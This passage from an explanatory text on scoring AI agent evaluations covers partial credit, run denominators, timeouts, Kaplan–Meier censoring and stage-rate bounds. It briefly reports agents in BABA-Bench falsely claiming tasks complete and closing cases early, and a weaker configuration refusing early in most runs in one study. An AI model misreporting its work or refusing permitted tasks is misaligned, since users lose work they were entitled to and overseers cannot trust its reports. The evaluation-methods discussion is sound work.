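A pass rate of 2.6% on the hardest tier is one task out of 38, so these five combinations are practically tied on strict success. Their mean scores range from 0% to 12.8%, which is enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom but not to rank the first two rows. The gap between those two rows is smaller than the standard deviation of Codex with GPT-5.5, whose score varied by about 2 points over three repeats.

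These results cover models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and the best overall pass rate across all three tiers was 24.0%. Newer models do better. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, which uses a slightly different set of public tasks, lists pass rates of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Their mean scores are 63.2% and 59.3%, so pass rates are still well below mean scores.

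The scores in *Agents' Last Exam* are fairly strict. Most tasks use a *gate-and-score* rule, under which the output gets a quality score only if it meets a yes/no condition (the gate). For example, a program for a cutting machine scores 0 if it makes the tool collide with anything, however good the rest of the program is. Otherwise, the software measures how closely the finished surface matches the design. The score is g × q, where the gate g is 0 or 1 and the quality q is between 0 and 1.

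If the same program were scored on a simple checklist of four equally weighted items, and it failed only the one for avoiding collisions, it would score 75%. The gate is the better rule here, because no one can use a program that wrecks the machine. But the gate gives a 0 to everything from an empty file to a program with a single collision, so partial credit separates weak agents less well.

*SkillHorizon* has no such gate on its partial score. *Local-goal completion* is the share of a task's separate business goals that the agent has met when the run ends. *Task success* requires all the final conditions, including those that connect one piece of work to another. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks into five sizes by the amount of text that the scripted solution exchanges with the tools, from up to 64K tokens to between 512K and 1M. The two measures rank GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash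 in opposite orders on the larger tasks (local-goal completion first, then task success):

| | Up to 64K | 256K to 512K | 512K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% / 51.4% | 44.9% / 5.7% | 34.1% / 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% / 78.6% | 38.5% / 25.2% | 21.3% / 8.1% |

On the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met more of the goals but finished only 4 tasks out of 210, compared with 17 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every successful run met all of its goals, the failed runs met about 33% of theirs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 14% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer might see more promise in GPT-5.6 Sol, but a customer would be better off with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

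A high partial score is also weaker evidence of success on a long task than on a short one. Among runs that met at least 90% of their goals, 95.3% succeeded on the smallest tasks and 71.6% on the largest. The most extreme case was finance, where GPT-5.6 Sol's local-goal completion fell from 93.7% on the smallest tasks to 85.8% on the largest, while its task success fell from 66.7% to zero.

For this reason partial credit is a poor substitute for the full-run rate, although it is a useful second number when that rate is near zero. The AI Security Institute published both for its 32-step test in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed a run. Most of the six-step gap between the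 models therefore came from the three complete runs, and Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got only slightly further than the average Opus 4.6 run.

### Weights and the number of stages

Most partial scores are weighted averages. Give stage k a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $r_k$ be the share of runs that passed it. The mean score is then

$$\text{mean score} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K.$$

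The kitchen robot passed its four stages in 9, 8, 4 and 3 of its ten runs. With equal weights, it scores 60%. An evaluator who thinks the later stages matter more might use weights of 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%, which give 44%. Other weights could give any score from 30%, with all the weight on the last stage, to 90%, with all of it on the first.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the evaluator still decides where one stage ends and the next begins. Suppose we divide fetching into finding, gripping and lifting the bottle, and the same nine runs pass all three. There are now six stages, and the score rises to 70%. If we instead combine fetching and opening into one stage, the score falls to 50%. The robot did the same thing in each case, and its full-run success rate is still 30%.

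Such choices can change which of two agents scores higher. One robot might always fetch and open the bottle but never pour, while another completes the whole task in four runs out of ten and fails at the first stage in the other six. With four equal stages, the first robot scores 50% and the second 40%. If fetching and opening count as one stage, the first drops to 33%. The second stays at 40% however the evaluator divides or weights the task, because each of its runs passes every stage or none.

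Percentages are also hard to compare between tasks of different lengths. Mean local-goal completion in *SkillHorizon* fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. In six of its seven business areas, the agents still met a greater number of goals on the largest tasks, but the number required grew faster.

When tasks have different numbers of goals, the evaluator can also average in two ways. Suppose an agent meets all 4 goals of a small task and 10 of the 40 goals of a large one. Weighting each task equally, as in *SkillHorizon*, gives a mean of 62.5%. Weighting each goal equally gives 14 out of 44, or 32%. The first method is better for judging how an agent does on a typical task, and the second for judging how much of the total work it completes.

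The list of goals may change during a run. In *MAGMA-Bench*, users can revise the mission, interrupt it or add a request while the robots are working. Suppose a robot starts with four deliveries and completes two. The user then cancels one of the others and adds two new ones, and the robot completes the remaining original delivery and one of the new ones. It has completed three of the four original deliveries (75%), four of the five that the user still wants (80%), and four of the six that the user ever asked for (67%). The 80% seems fairest, since a robot shouldn't lose credit for obeying a cancellation. But an evaluator has to choose a rule before seeing the results.

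### Which runs belong in the denominator

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run on its hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, because an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run.

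GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 100% if we leave out the stopped run and 92% if we count it as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable, since the fault gives no evidence about what the model would have done. But a reader who sees only "100%" can't tell that a run is missing, so it is clearer to write "11 of 11 completed runs, with one stopped by an infrastructure fault". If s of n completed runs succeeded and faults stopped another m, the success rate had every run finished would have been between s/(n + m) and (s + m)/(n + m). This range is narrow with one missing run in twelve, but it would be much wider with five.

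Leaving out interrupted runs can also introduce bias, even if faults occur at random, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, so the slower model was more exposed to faults. Suppose another agent's successful runs take 10 hours, its failing runs take 40, and each hour brings a 1% chance of a fault. Faults will stop about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded and 33% of those that would have failed. If the true success rate is 50%, the completed runs will show about 57%.

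A fault may also make a test easier without stopping the run. EconoTimes reports that a configuration error in the institute's test of the two Astra models gave them access to more internal resources than intended. Runs under conditions other than the stated ones are invalid in the sense that they measure something slightly different. An evaluator can repeat them or publish them with a description of the error, but shouldn't remove only the failures.

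It can be hard to tell a broken test from a bad agent. Before scoring a batch of runs, Kolli and colleagues check whether it is valid by looking for problems such as errors, failed logins and early refusals. They recommend discarding or repeating invalid batches. In their study, the weaker configuration failed this check, refusing early in 73% of its 150 runs and returning real data in 21%. The stronger configuration never refused early and returned real data in 73% of its runs. Since both used the same tools and instructions, the refusals look more like the model's behaviour than a fault in the test.

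A refusal should count as a failure unless the logs show that something outside the agent caused it. If none of the refusing runs returned real data, excluding them would leave the weaker configuration with real data in 21 of its 27 remaining runs (78%), and it would appear to do better than the stronger one.

The same principle applies to aborted runs. If an operator stops a robot because it is about to hit someone, the robot has failed. If the operator stops it because of a fire alarm, the run may be excluded and, ideally, repeated from the same starting position. It is best if the person who decides whether to exclude a run doesn't know how well it was going. A run that reaches its time or money limit stays in the denominator, because the test has worked as designed.

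Sometimes a run is valid but the checker can't determine whether it succeeded, perhaps because a log is missing. Kolli and colleagues label such a result *unknown*, leave it out of the pass rate and report the share of decided results as *coverage*. Their other verdicts are yes, partial and no, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. For example, three yes, two partial, three no and two unknown verdicts give a pass rate of (3 + 1)/8 = 50% with 80% coverage. Because partial verdicts earn half credit, this "pass rate" is a mean partial-credit score, and eight partial verdicts would also give 50% even though no run fully succeeded.

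When a test deliberately disturbs the agent, runs in which the disturbance never happens belong in the denominator of the full-run rate but not of a recovery rate. The same is true of the runs that never reached Shao and colleagues' gating checkpoint. *MAGMA-Bench*, for example, schedules some failures, such as a missed grasp, for a particular stage. The failure happens only if the agent reaches that stage and uses a suitable skill there, so an agent that fails earlier never encounters it.

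All the runs in a denominator should also come from the same version of the agent. The institute (AISI) later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step task, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The earlier version had succeeded in 3 of 10. Pooling these results would give 9 of 20, but this 45% wouldn't describe either version. The increase from 3 to 6 may not all be improvement, since with ten runs each a difference of that size could be due to chance.

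Pilot runs are the easiest to leave out of the record. Evaluators need them to find bugs, set time limits and adjust pass conditions, and they don't belong in the final count because the test was still changing. But an evaluator who decides that a batch was "only a pilot" after seeing a poor result is selecting the data. If an agent's true success rate is 30% and the evaluator runs two batches of five and publishes the better one, the published rate will average 41%. To avoid this, the evaluator can label pilots before they start and publish how many there were and what changed afterwards.

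## Time limits and how to score a timeout

A run that reaches its time limit before it finishes is a *timeout*. It counts as a failure in the full-run success rate, as a broken bottle does, but it is weaker evidence of the robot's ability because the robot might have finished a minute later. The number of timeouts also depends on the limit the evaluator chose.

### Limits on stages, runs and resources

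An evaluator can limit the time for each stage, the whole run or both. The game study gave each stage a fixed time. If the kitchen robot has ten minutes for the whole run, it can spend six of them pouring and still succeed by finishing the other three stages in four. The same run fails at pouring if each stage is limited to two and a half minutes. Stage limits stop one hard stage from using up all the time, which helps if the evaluator wants data on later stages. But a user who needs the task done in ten minutes doesn't care how the robot divides them, so a limit on the whole run usually suits the full-run success rate better.

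The limit can apply to time, steps, tokens or money. A time limit is easy to understand, but whether a run meets it also depends on the speed of the servers. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), where agents judge whether attackers could exploit known software flaws, 98.2% of runs finished within ten minutes. Most of the timeouts came from two models. Kimi K2.6 mainly timed out on long analyses of large codebases, while MiniMax-M2.7 timed out mostly because its hosting service responded slowly.

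A step limit doesn't depend on server speed, but steps differ in size, since one agent may run a single command per step and another a long script. Token limits and cost limits can favour different models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks. GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and cost $235, while Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105. A limit of 100 million tokens would mostly constrain Fable 5.2, and a limit of $150 would mostly constrain Astra.

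Evaluators also have to decide which time to count and how to score unfinished work. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write bug-finding programs, counts the time that the model and its tools take but excludes waits for computing resources, maintenance pauses and the final grading. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, records a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission file. *Agents' Last Exam* scores whatever files exist at its five-hour cap, which 3.8% of runs reached.

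### How runs end without success

A timeout is only one of several ways for a run to end without success:

| Ending | Example with the kitchen robot | Full-run success rate | Time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | It is still pouring after ten minutes | Failure | More than ten minutes |
| Early stop | It reports that it has finished, but the bottle is still on the table | Failure | Infinite |
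| Unrecoverable failure | It drops the bottle, which breaks | Failure | Infinite |
| Manual stop | An operator presses the emergency button because the arm is about to hit someone | Failure | Infinite |
| Infrastructure fault | The power fails after four minutes | Left out, with a note | More than four minutes |

"Infinite" means that the run would not have succeeded even with unlimited time. The last column affects any measure of speed, but not the success rate.

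Some studies combine these endings. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) limits each run to 3,000 seconds and to 25 or 40 rounds, depending on the agent software. It counts a run as a "system-level failure" if it reaches either limit or crashes on a tool error. Readers can't tell from that total how many agents were slow, how many got stuck in a loop, and how many had their software crash.

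A fault in the test setup can also look like a timeout. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected difficult tasks from many benchmarks and checked them by hand. In four of the tasks, the checker waited for events that the testing software never triggered, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. If all agents time out on the same task, the evaluator should check the task before counting the timeouts as agent failures.

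### Ten completion times and a moving limit

Suppose two kitchen robots each make ten runs, and the evaluator lets every run continue until the robot finishes. The times in minutes, in ascending order, are:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 26 | 35 |
| Robot B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 |

Robot A is fast when things go well but sometimes takes very long. Robot B is steadier. With a time limit, their success rates would have been:

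| Limit | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Robot B | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Robot A wins with a ten-minute limit, robot B wins with fifteen, and they tie with forty. Each result is correct for its time limit, but an evaluator who reports only "50% against 30%" leaves out the limit, which determines the ranking.

Changing the time limit can also reverse the ranking of real systems. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) compared a small trained language model with a symbolic heuristic on 100 problems. With ten minutes per attempt, the model solved slightly more problems on average (42.0 against 41.8), but with fifteen minutes the heuristic solved more (44.2 against 43.0).

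### Why average durations mislead

An evaluator may also want to know how fast the robots are. With the ten-minute limit, robot A has five timeouts and robot B has seven. It is tempting to average only the successful runs, or to enter each timeout as ten minutes:

| Mean time in minutes | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten runs, without a limit | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Ten-minute limit, timeouts dropped | 6.0 | 8.7 |
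| Ten-minute limit, timeouts entered as ten minutes | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Robot B is faster on average, but dropping timeouts and entering them at the time limit both make robot A look faster. Dropping them removes the slowest runs. It also makes a robot look slower when the limit is longer. Raising the limit from ten to twenty minutes increases the mean for robot A's successful runs from 6.0 to 8.7 minutes. Entering timeouts at the limit keeps all the runs but treats a 35-minute run as if it had taken ten minutes.

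If many runs fail, the second method's average depends mostly on the time limit. *OSCAR* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that must find a way past temporary obstacles. One simple navigation method permanently gave up on every blocked path, which could leave a robot with no route to the goal. It succeeded in only 13.1% of episodes, and the average counted each failure as one hour. The mean time was 3,136 seconds, although these figures imply that successful episodes took only about a minute. If the trapped robots had stayed trapped, a two-hour limit would have roughly doubled the mean.

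### Censoring and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

A better method uses the fact that a timed-out run would have taken longer than the limit. A duration known only to exceed some value is called a *censored observation*. Sahak and colleagues deal with the same problem when their robot waits behind an obstacle. If the robot takes another path after 30 seconds, its data show only that the obstacle stayed for more than 30 seconds.

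Suppose the evaluator tests robot A with a twenty-minute limit, and power failures interrupt two of the ten runs. The run that would have taken 8 minutes ends after 6.5, and the one that would have taken 26 ends after 10. The evaluator sees these times, where a plus sign marks a censored one:

4, 5, 6, 6.5+, 7, 10+, 14, 17, 20+, 20+

Six of the ten runs finished within twenty minutes. The estimated share of runs that would finish in that time is 60% if the two interrupted runs count as failures and 75% if they are left out. But the run that was interrupted after ten minutes does show that the robot hadn't finished by then. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses this information by counting each interrupted run as unfinished until the time it was interrupted and leaving it out after that.

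At each time when a run finishes, the evaluator counts the runs still under observation just before it and calculates the share of them that continue. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated share of runs that are still unfinished:

| Minute | Still under observation | Finish | Share that continue | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80.0% |
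| 6 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70.0% |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58.3% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43.8% |
| 17 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 29.2% |

Between minutes 6 and 7, the number under observation falls from eight to six because one run finishes and a power failure interrupts another. The interrupted run counts in the denominator up to that point and then drops out. In symbols, if $d_j$ runs finish at time $t_j$ and $n_j$ were under observation just before, then

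$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

The estimated success rate within twenty minutes is 1 − 0.292, or 70.8%. Without the power failures, seven of the ten runs would have finished in time. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate is still uncertain. The usual standard error is Greenwood's formula,

$$\mathrm{SE}\big(\hat S(t)\big) = \hat S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{t_j\le t}\frac{d_j}{n_j(n_j-d_j)}},$$

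which gives about 17 percentage points here.

If the limit is the only cause of censoring and is the same for all runs, the estimator gives the ordinary success rate at every time up to the limit. Its result differs from that rate only when observation ends at different times for different runs. The estimator also assumes that the reason observation ended is unrelated to how the run would have continued. This is usually true of a power failure. If an operator stops runs that look hopeless, the assumption fails, because the estimator treats those runs as if they had the same chance of finishing as the rest.

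The event can also be a failure, and in the two studies below a censored run is the best possible result. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives language-model agents a version of the marshmallow test and records when each gives in. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the first step at which an agent makes a claim that it should put off, and censors agents that last all 20 steps.

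### The restricted mean time

We can't calculate robot A's mean completion time from the censored data, since nothing in it shows whether the last runs would have taken 21 minutes or 21 hours. We can calculate the *restricted mean time*, the average time that a run spends unfinished up to a chosen cutoff τ. It is the area under the curve of unfinished runs:

$$\mathrm{RMST}(\tau)=\int_0^\tau \hat S(t)\,dt.$$

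For robot A and a cutoff of twenty minutes, all runs are unfinished for the first 4 minutes, 90% for the next minute, 80% for the one after that, and so on:

$$4 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 7(0.583) + 3(0.438) + 3(0.292) \approx 12.7 \text{ minutes}.$$

Robot B finished all its runs within twenty minutes, so its restricted mean equals its ordinary mean of 11.5 minutes. A ten-minute cutoff reverses the order, with restricted means of about 8.2 minutes for robot A and 9.6 for robot B.

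We also got 9.6 by entering robot B's timeouts as ten minutes. If the evaluator watches every run up to the limit, that simple average is a correct restricted mean. Calling it the robot's completion time without stating the cutoff is a mistake.

### The rules of PhAIL

The robot benchmark *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) treats timeouts and unrecoverable failures differently in the same analysis. A robot arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Four learned policies took turns controlling it in random order, and the operator didn't know which one was running. Each run contained many placements, each timed from the end of the previous one.

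When a run ran out of time with items left, Arkhangelskiy treated the unfinished placement as a censored observation, reasoning that the policy was still working and might have succeeded. He assigned an infinite duration when an item fell outside the workspace, when the robot dropped an item and hadn't collected it by the end, and when a placement triggered a safety stop.

Censoring failed runs can inflate the estimated success rate. Suppose a kitchen robot finishes five of its ten runs at minute 5 and breaks the bottle at minute 2 in the other five. If we censor the failed runs at minute 2, only five runs remain under observation at minute 5, and all of them finish, so the estimated success rate is 100%. If we instead assign the failed runs infinite durations, all ten runs stay in the denominator and the estimate is 50%, which is correct.

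Censoring can also be too generous to a timeout. A robot that stands motionless in front of the bin until time runs out would never have finished, but under PhAIL's rules its duration is censored. The estimator then treats that placement as just as likely to finish as others that had already taken that long.

For the restricted mean, PhAIL uses a cutoff of 240 seconds and enters each infinite duration as 240. It compares the result with that of a person controlling the same arm remotely:

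| | Restricted mean per placement | Speed relative to the person | Success within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10.5 s | 100% | |
| OpenPI | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 47% |
| GR00T | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 51% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 44% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | |

OpenPI and GR00T swap places between the first two columns because the relative speed weights the four objects equally. ACT ranks ahead of both on another measure, the chance that a policy places an object faster than the person. Like robot A, ACT has more very quick successes but does worse over the full 240 seconds. These rankings depend on how much weight the evaluator gives to quick successes, so Arkhangelskiy recommends publishing the whole curve of success against time.

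The whole curve can also reveal differences that a single limit misses. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* measures the largest vertical gap between two curves. When Arkhangelskiy resampled the data with 25 runs per policy and object, the test distinguished GR00T from ACT at least 80% of the time. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds didn't reach 80% even with 30 runs. Resampling treats the differences in the original data as real, so it may overstate how well the test would do on new runs. A significant result shows only that the two curves differ, and if they cross, which policy is better still depends on the time limit.

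### When a timeout is simply a failure

None of this is necessary if the question is whether an agent succeeds within a fixed time limit. A timeout is then a failure, because the evaluator knows that the run did not succeed in time. A guest who must leave in ten minutes won't benefit from a drink that takes twelve, and a security team with a deadline for fixing a flaw won't benefit from a fix that comes after it. The evaluator should report the limit with the result, as in "5 of 10 runs succeeded within ten minutes".

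Treating a timeout as censored makes sense for questions about times beyond the limit, such as how long an agent would take to finish with no limit. Even then, the data can't show what happens after the longest observed time.

Evaluators can check how much the choice of time limit matters by rescoring the same runs with lower limits. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which compares agents on reasoning problems with checkable answers, did this with 17 lower limits. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, at least one lower limit kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. A somewhat shorter limit would therefore have changed most of the success rates very little.

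### Running out of time and stopping too soon

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 language models a time limit of 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a data-processing program or reproducing a published experiment. The grader gives partial credit for subtasks, which add up to a reward between 0 and 1. A task counts as resolved if its reward is at least 0.95.

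Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (about 79%) timed out. Another 19% ended because the agent stopped by itself, and 3% because of errors in the testing software. The benchmark's other totals imply 732 unresolved runs, 72 more than this breakdown covers. Depending on how those 72 ended, between 71% and 81% of all unresolved runs timed out.

Most of the timed-out runs were far from complete. Their mean reward was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Even with a few more minutes, most of them would probably still have failed. However, reward is an imperfect measure of the remaining work, because a program that fails most of the hidden tests may need only one correction.

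In another benchmark, by contrast, agents usually failed by stopping too early. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated 47 cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by arranging a prescription and ordering a walker. Each run had a limit of 150 actions. Of the 1,053 runs that didn't reach all the required outcomes, 744 (71%) ended because the agent closed the case with work still to do, and 219 (21%) reached the limit.

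Many of these agents apparently treated the task as finished. Reviewers found 717 final summaries in which the agent clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these claims (32%) were false. The reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate, so the exact share is uncertain. Accuracy differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were correct 30% of the time.

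For agents that stop early, a higher limit is unlikely to help much. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit. The model mostly lacked a good plan. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave it a route they had checked, the share of its runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%.

The share of timeouts depends on the agent, the limit and the software around the model. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* took 88.9 minutes on average, so the 90-minute limit was tight. In *BABA-Bench*, most models averaged fewer than 100 of their 150 allowed actions. The two benchmarks therefore don't show that command-line agents are slow or that patient-care agents stop too early. Shi and colleagues found that, on the same tasks, the timeout rate was 42% with a simple general-purpose harness and 26% with the model developers' own agent software and similar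 tools.

### Success as a function of budget

If results depend heavily on the limit, an evaluator can report success for a range of limits. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an agent by a function s(x), its score after using an amount x of some resource. The score can be a success rate, and the resource can be time, tokens or money. Evaluators usually report one point on this curve, the score at a fixed budget. They can also report the budget an agent needs to reach a fixed score, or the score at which using more of the resource stops helping.

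For the two kitchen robots, the curve shows the share of runs that finish within x minutes. Robot A needs 8 minutes to reach a 50% success rate, and robot B needs 11. Robot A needs 26 minutes to reach 90%, and robot B needs 14. A buyer who can tolerate failures might choose A, but one who needs reliability would choose B.

METR also discusses the *cost of pass*, the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. This is the expected cost of one success if the user keeps trying and the attempts are independent. With a ten-minute limit, robot A's attempts take 8.0 minutes on average and half succeed, so the expected time per success is 16 minutes. Robot B's attempts take 9.6 minutes and 30% succeed, so its expected time is 32 minutes. With a twenty-minute limit, the expected times are 17.3 minutes for A and 11.5 for B. Stopping at ten minutes and starting again is therefore slightly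 faster for robot A, but takes much longer for robot B, which needs more time to finish.

Longer time limits can change conclusions about real agents too. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, were timeouts. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were extended to as much as 32 times the original, because the weaker harness had mainly been slower. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

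Cole and colleagues tested six models on tasks with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They varied the limit from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and scored the quality of the engineering work, not the success rate. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

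Running each agent once with the longest time limit and reading its results at shorter limits from the logs would take less compute than a separate run for each limit. METR warns that this works only if an agent's actions don't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has a week may plan differently from one that knows it has a day.

Cole and colleagues found that the time limit a model is told it has can have a large effect on its score. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. An evaluator who cut the eight-hour logs at four hours would therefore have overestimated how well the model does when told it has four.

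For agents that are told their time limit, each point on the curve of success against time limit needs its own runs. With only ten or twenty full runs, an evaluator can test perhaps two time limits, and should choose them based on the intended use before seeing any results.

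## How stage rates relate to the full-run rate

In uninterrupted runs, the conditional stage rates determine the full-run success rate exactly. All-runs stage rates only set upper and lower limits on it, and these are often far apart. To get a single estimate of the full-run rate from all-runs rates, an evaluator has to assume something about how success at one stage affects success at the others.

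### The chain rule

Write $A_k$ for the event that a run passes stage k. The probability of passing the first two stages is the probability of passing the first, times the probability of passing the second given that the run passed the first. Repeating this for every later stage gives the *chain rule*:

$$\Pr(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_K) = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(A_K \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{K-1}).$$

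The rule doesn't require the stages to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on success at all the earlier stages. The observed conditional rates multiply in the same way, and every count except the first and last cancels:

$$\frac{N_1}{n}\times\frac{N_2}{N_1}\times\dots\times\frac{N_K}{N_{K-1}} = \frac{N_K}{n}.$$

For the kitchen robot, the product of the conditional stage rates is 9/10 × 8/9 × 4/8 × 3/4 = 3/10, which is the observed full-run rate. Although the ten runs include 31 stage attempts, multiplying the conditional rates adds no precision, and the standard error is still 14.5 percentage points.

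Stage rates help with diagnosis. In the navigation missions of Shu and colleagues, adding completion checks and recovery raised full-run successes from 2 to 7 in 174 missions, a factor of 3.5. Dividing the new conditional rate by the old one at each stage gives factors of 1.52, 1.18, 1.83 and 1.06, whose product is 3.5. Most of the gain came from leaving the first building and entering the second, and very little came from the object search. The last factor is very uncertain because the old system reached that stage only ten times.

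### Limits that hold under any dependence

All-runs rates show how many runs passed each stage, but not whether they were the same runs. Let $p_k$ be the all-runs rate for stage k and F the full-run rate. A run that completes the route passes every stage, so F can't be higher than the lowest stage rate. For the lower limit, the share of runs that fail stage k is $1-p_k$. The share that fail at least one stage is at most the sum of these shares, and equals it only if no run fails twice. Therefore

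$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k-(K-1)\Big)\ \le\ F\ \le\ \min_k p_k.$$

If all the rates come from the same runs, the observed rates always satisfy these limits. If each stage was tested in separate runs, the limits still hold for the underlying probabilities, but the observed rates can break them by chance.

With six stages at 95% each, the full-run rate must be between 70% and 95%. With six stages at 80% each, it can be between 0% and 80%. For K stages, the lower limit is above zero only if the average stage rate is above 1 − 1/K, which is 83.3% for six stages. Only one of the 18 agent-route combinations in the game study meets that condition.

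How the failures are distributed determines where F falls within the limits. Let m be the average stage rate and c the average number of stages that a failed run fails. Then

$$F = 1-\frac{K(1-m)}{c}.$$

For a given average stage rate, the full-run rate is higher when the failures are concentrated in a few runs.

### The product baseline and why it fails

If the stages are independent, each conditional probability in the chain rule equals that stage's all-runs probability. The full-run rate is then the *product baseline*, $p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$. For example, if each of six stages has an 80% success rate, the full-run rate is 26%.

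This number shows how much failure to expect from length alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and it can't correct them, its chance of a perfect run falls below half at 69 steps. So a low success rate on a long task is not evidence that the agent gets worse as it goes on.

Real stages are often dependent, partly because some runs are better than others from start to finish. Suppose the kitchen robot passes each of its four stages 90% of the time in good light and 50% of the time in bad light, and half its runs have good light. Each stage then has a 70% success rate across all runs, and the product of the four rates is 24%. The true full-run rate is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.5⁴, or 36%. Differences between runs that affect all stages in the same direction always push the full-run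 rate above the product. The product is also too low when an evaluator averages stage rates over easy and hard tasks before multiplying, so Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying within each task and then averaging.

An early mistake can also make later stages harder. How this affects the comparison depends on how the evaluator measured the stage rates. With all-runs rates, failures cluster in the same runs, so the full-run rate exceeds the product of the stage rates. But if the stage rates come from separate tests with clean starting states, they leave out the damage from earlier mistakes, and the full-run rate falls below their product. For example, a test of opening that starts from a perfect grip doesn't measure the difficulty that a grip by the neck causes.

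*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that when computer-use agents worked across several applications, their wrong decisions went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely notice it.

When agents recover from errors, the full-run rate can be well above the product of error-free step rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a model in which an agent is working correctly, carrying an uncorrected error, or has failed permanently. At each step, a correct agent has a 3% chance of making an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal. With no recovery, 22% of agents would still be working correctly after 50 steps. If an agent carrying an error had a 20% chance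 per step of correcting it, 69% would be working correctly after 50 steps.

Stage tests from clean starts don't measure an agent's ability to recover from errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, further training on successful runs from clean starts raised a model's success rate from 9.2% to 13.8%, but its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%.

If an agent can succeed without passing every stage, as in the *Reveree* run that skipped half of them, the full-run rate can exceed the lowest stage rate. The limits above then don't apply, because they assume that success requires every stage.

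A shared time limit also makes stages dependent, since a slow pour leaves the kitchen robot less time to return the bottle. A test that gives each stage its own full time allowance won't show this dependence.

### The product baseline on the game data

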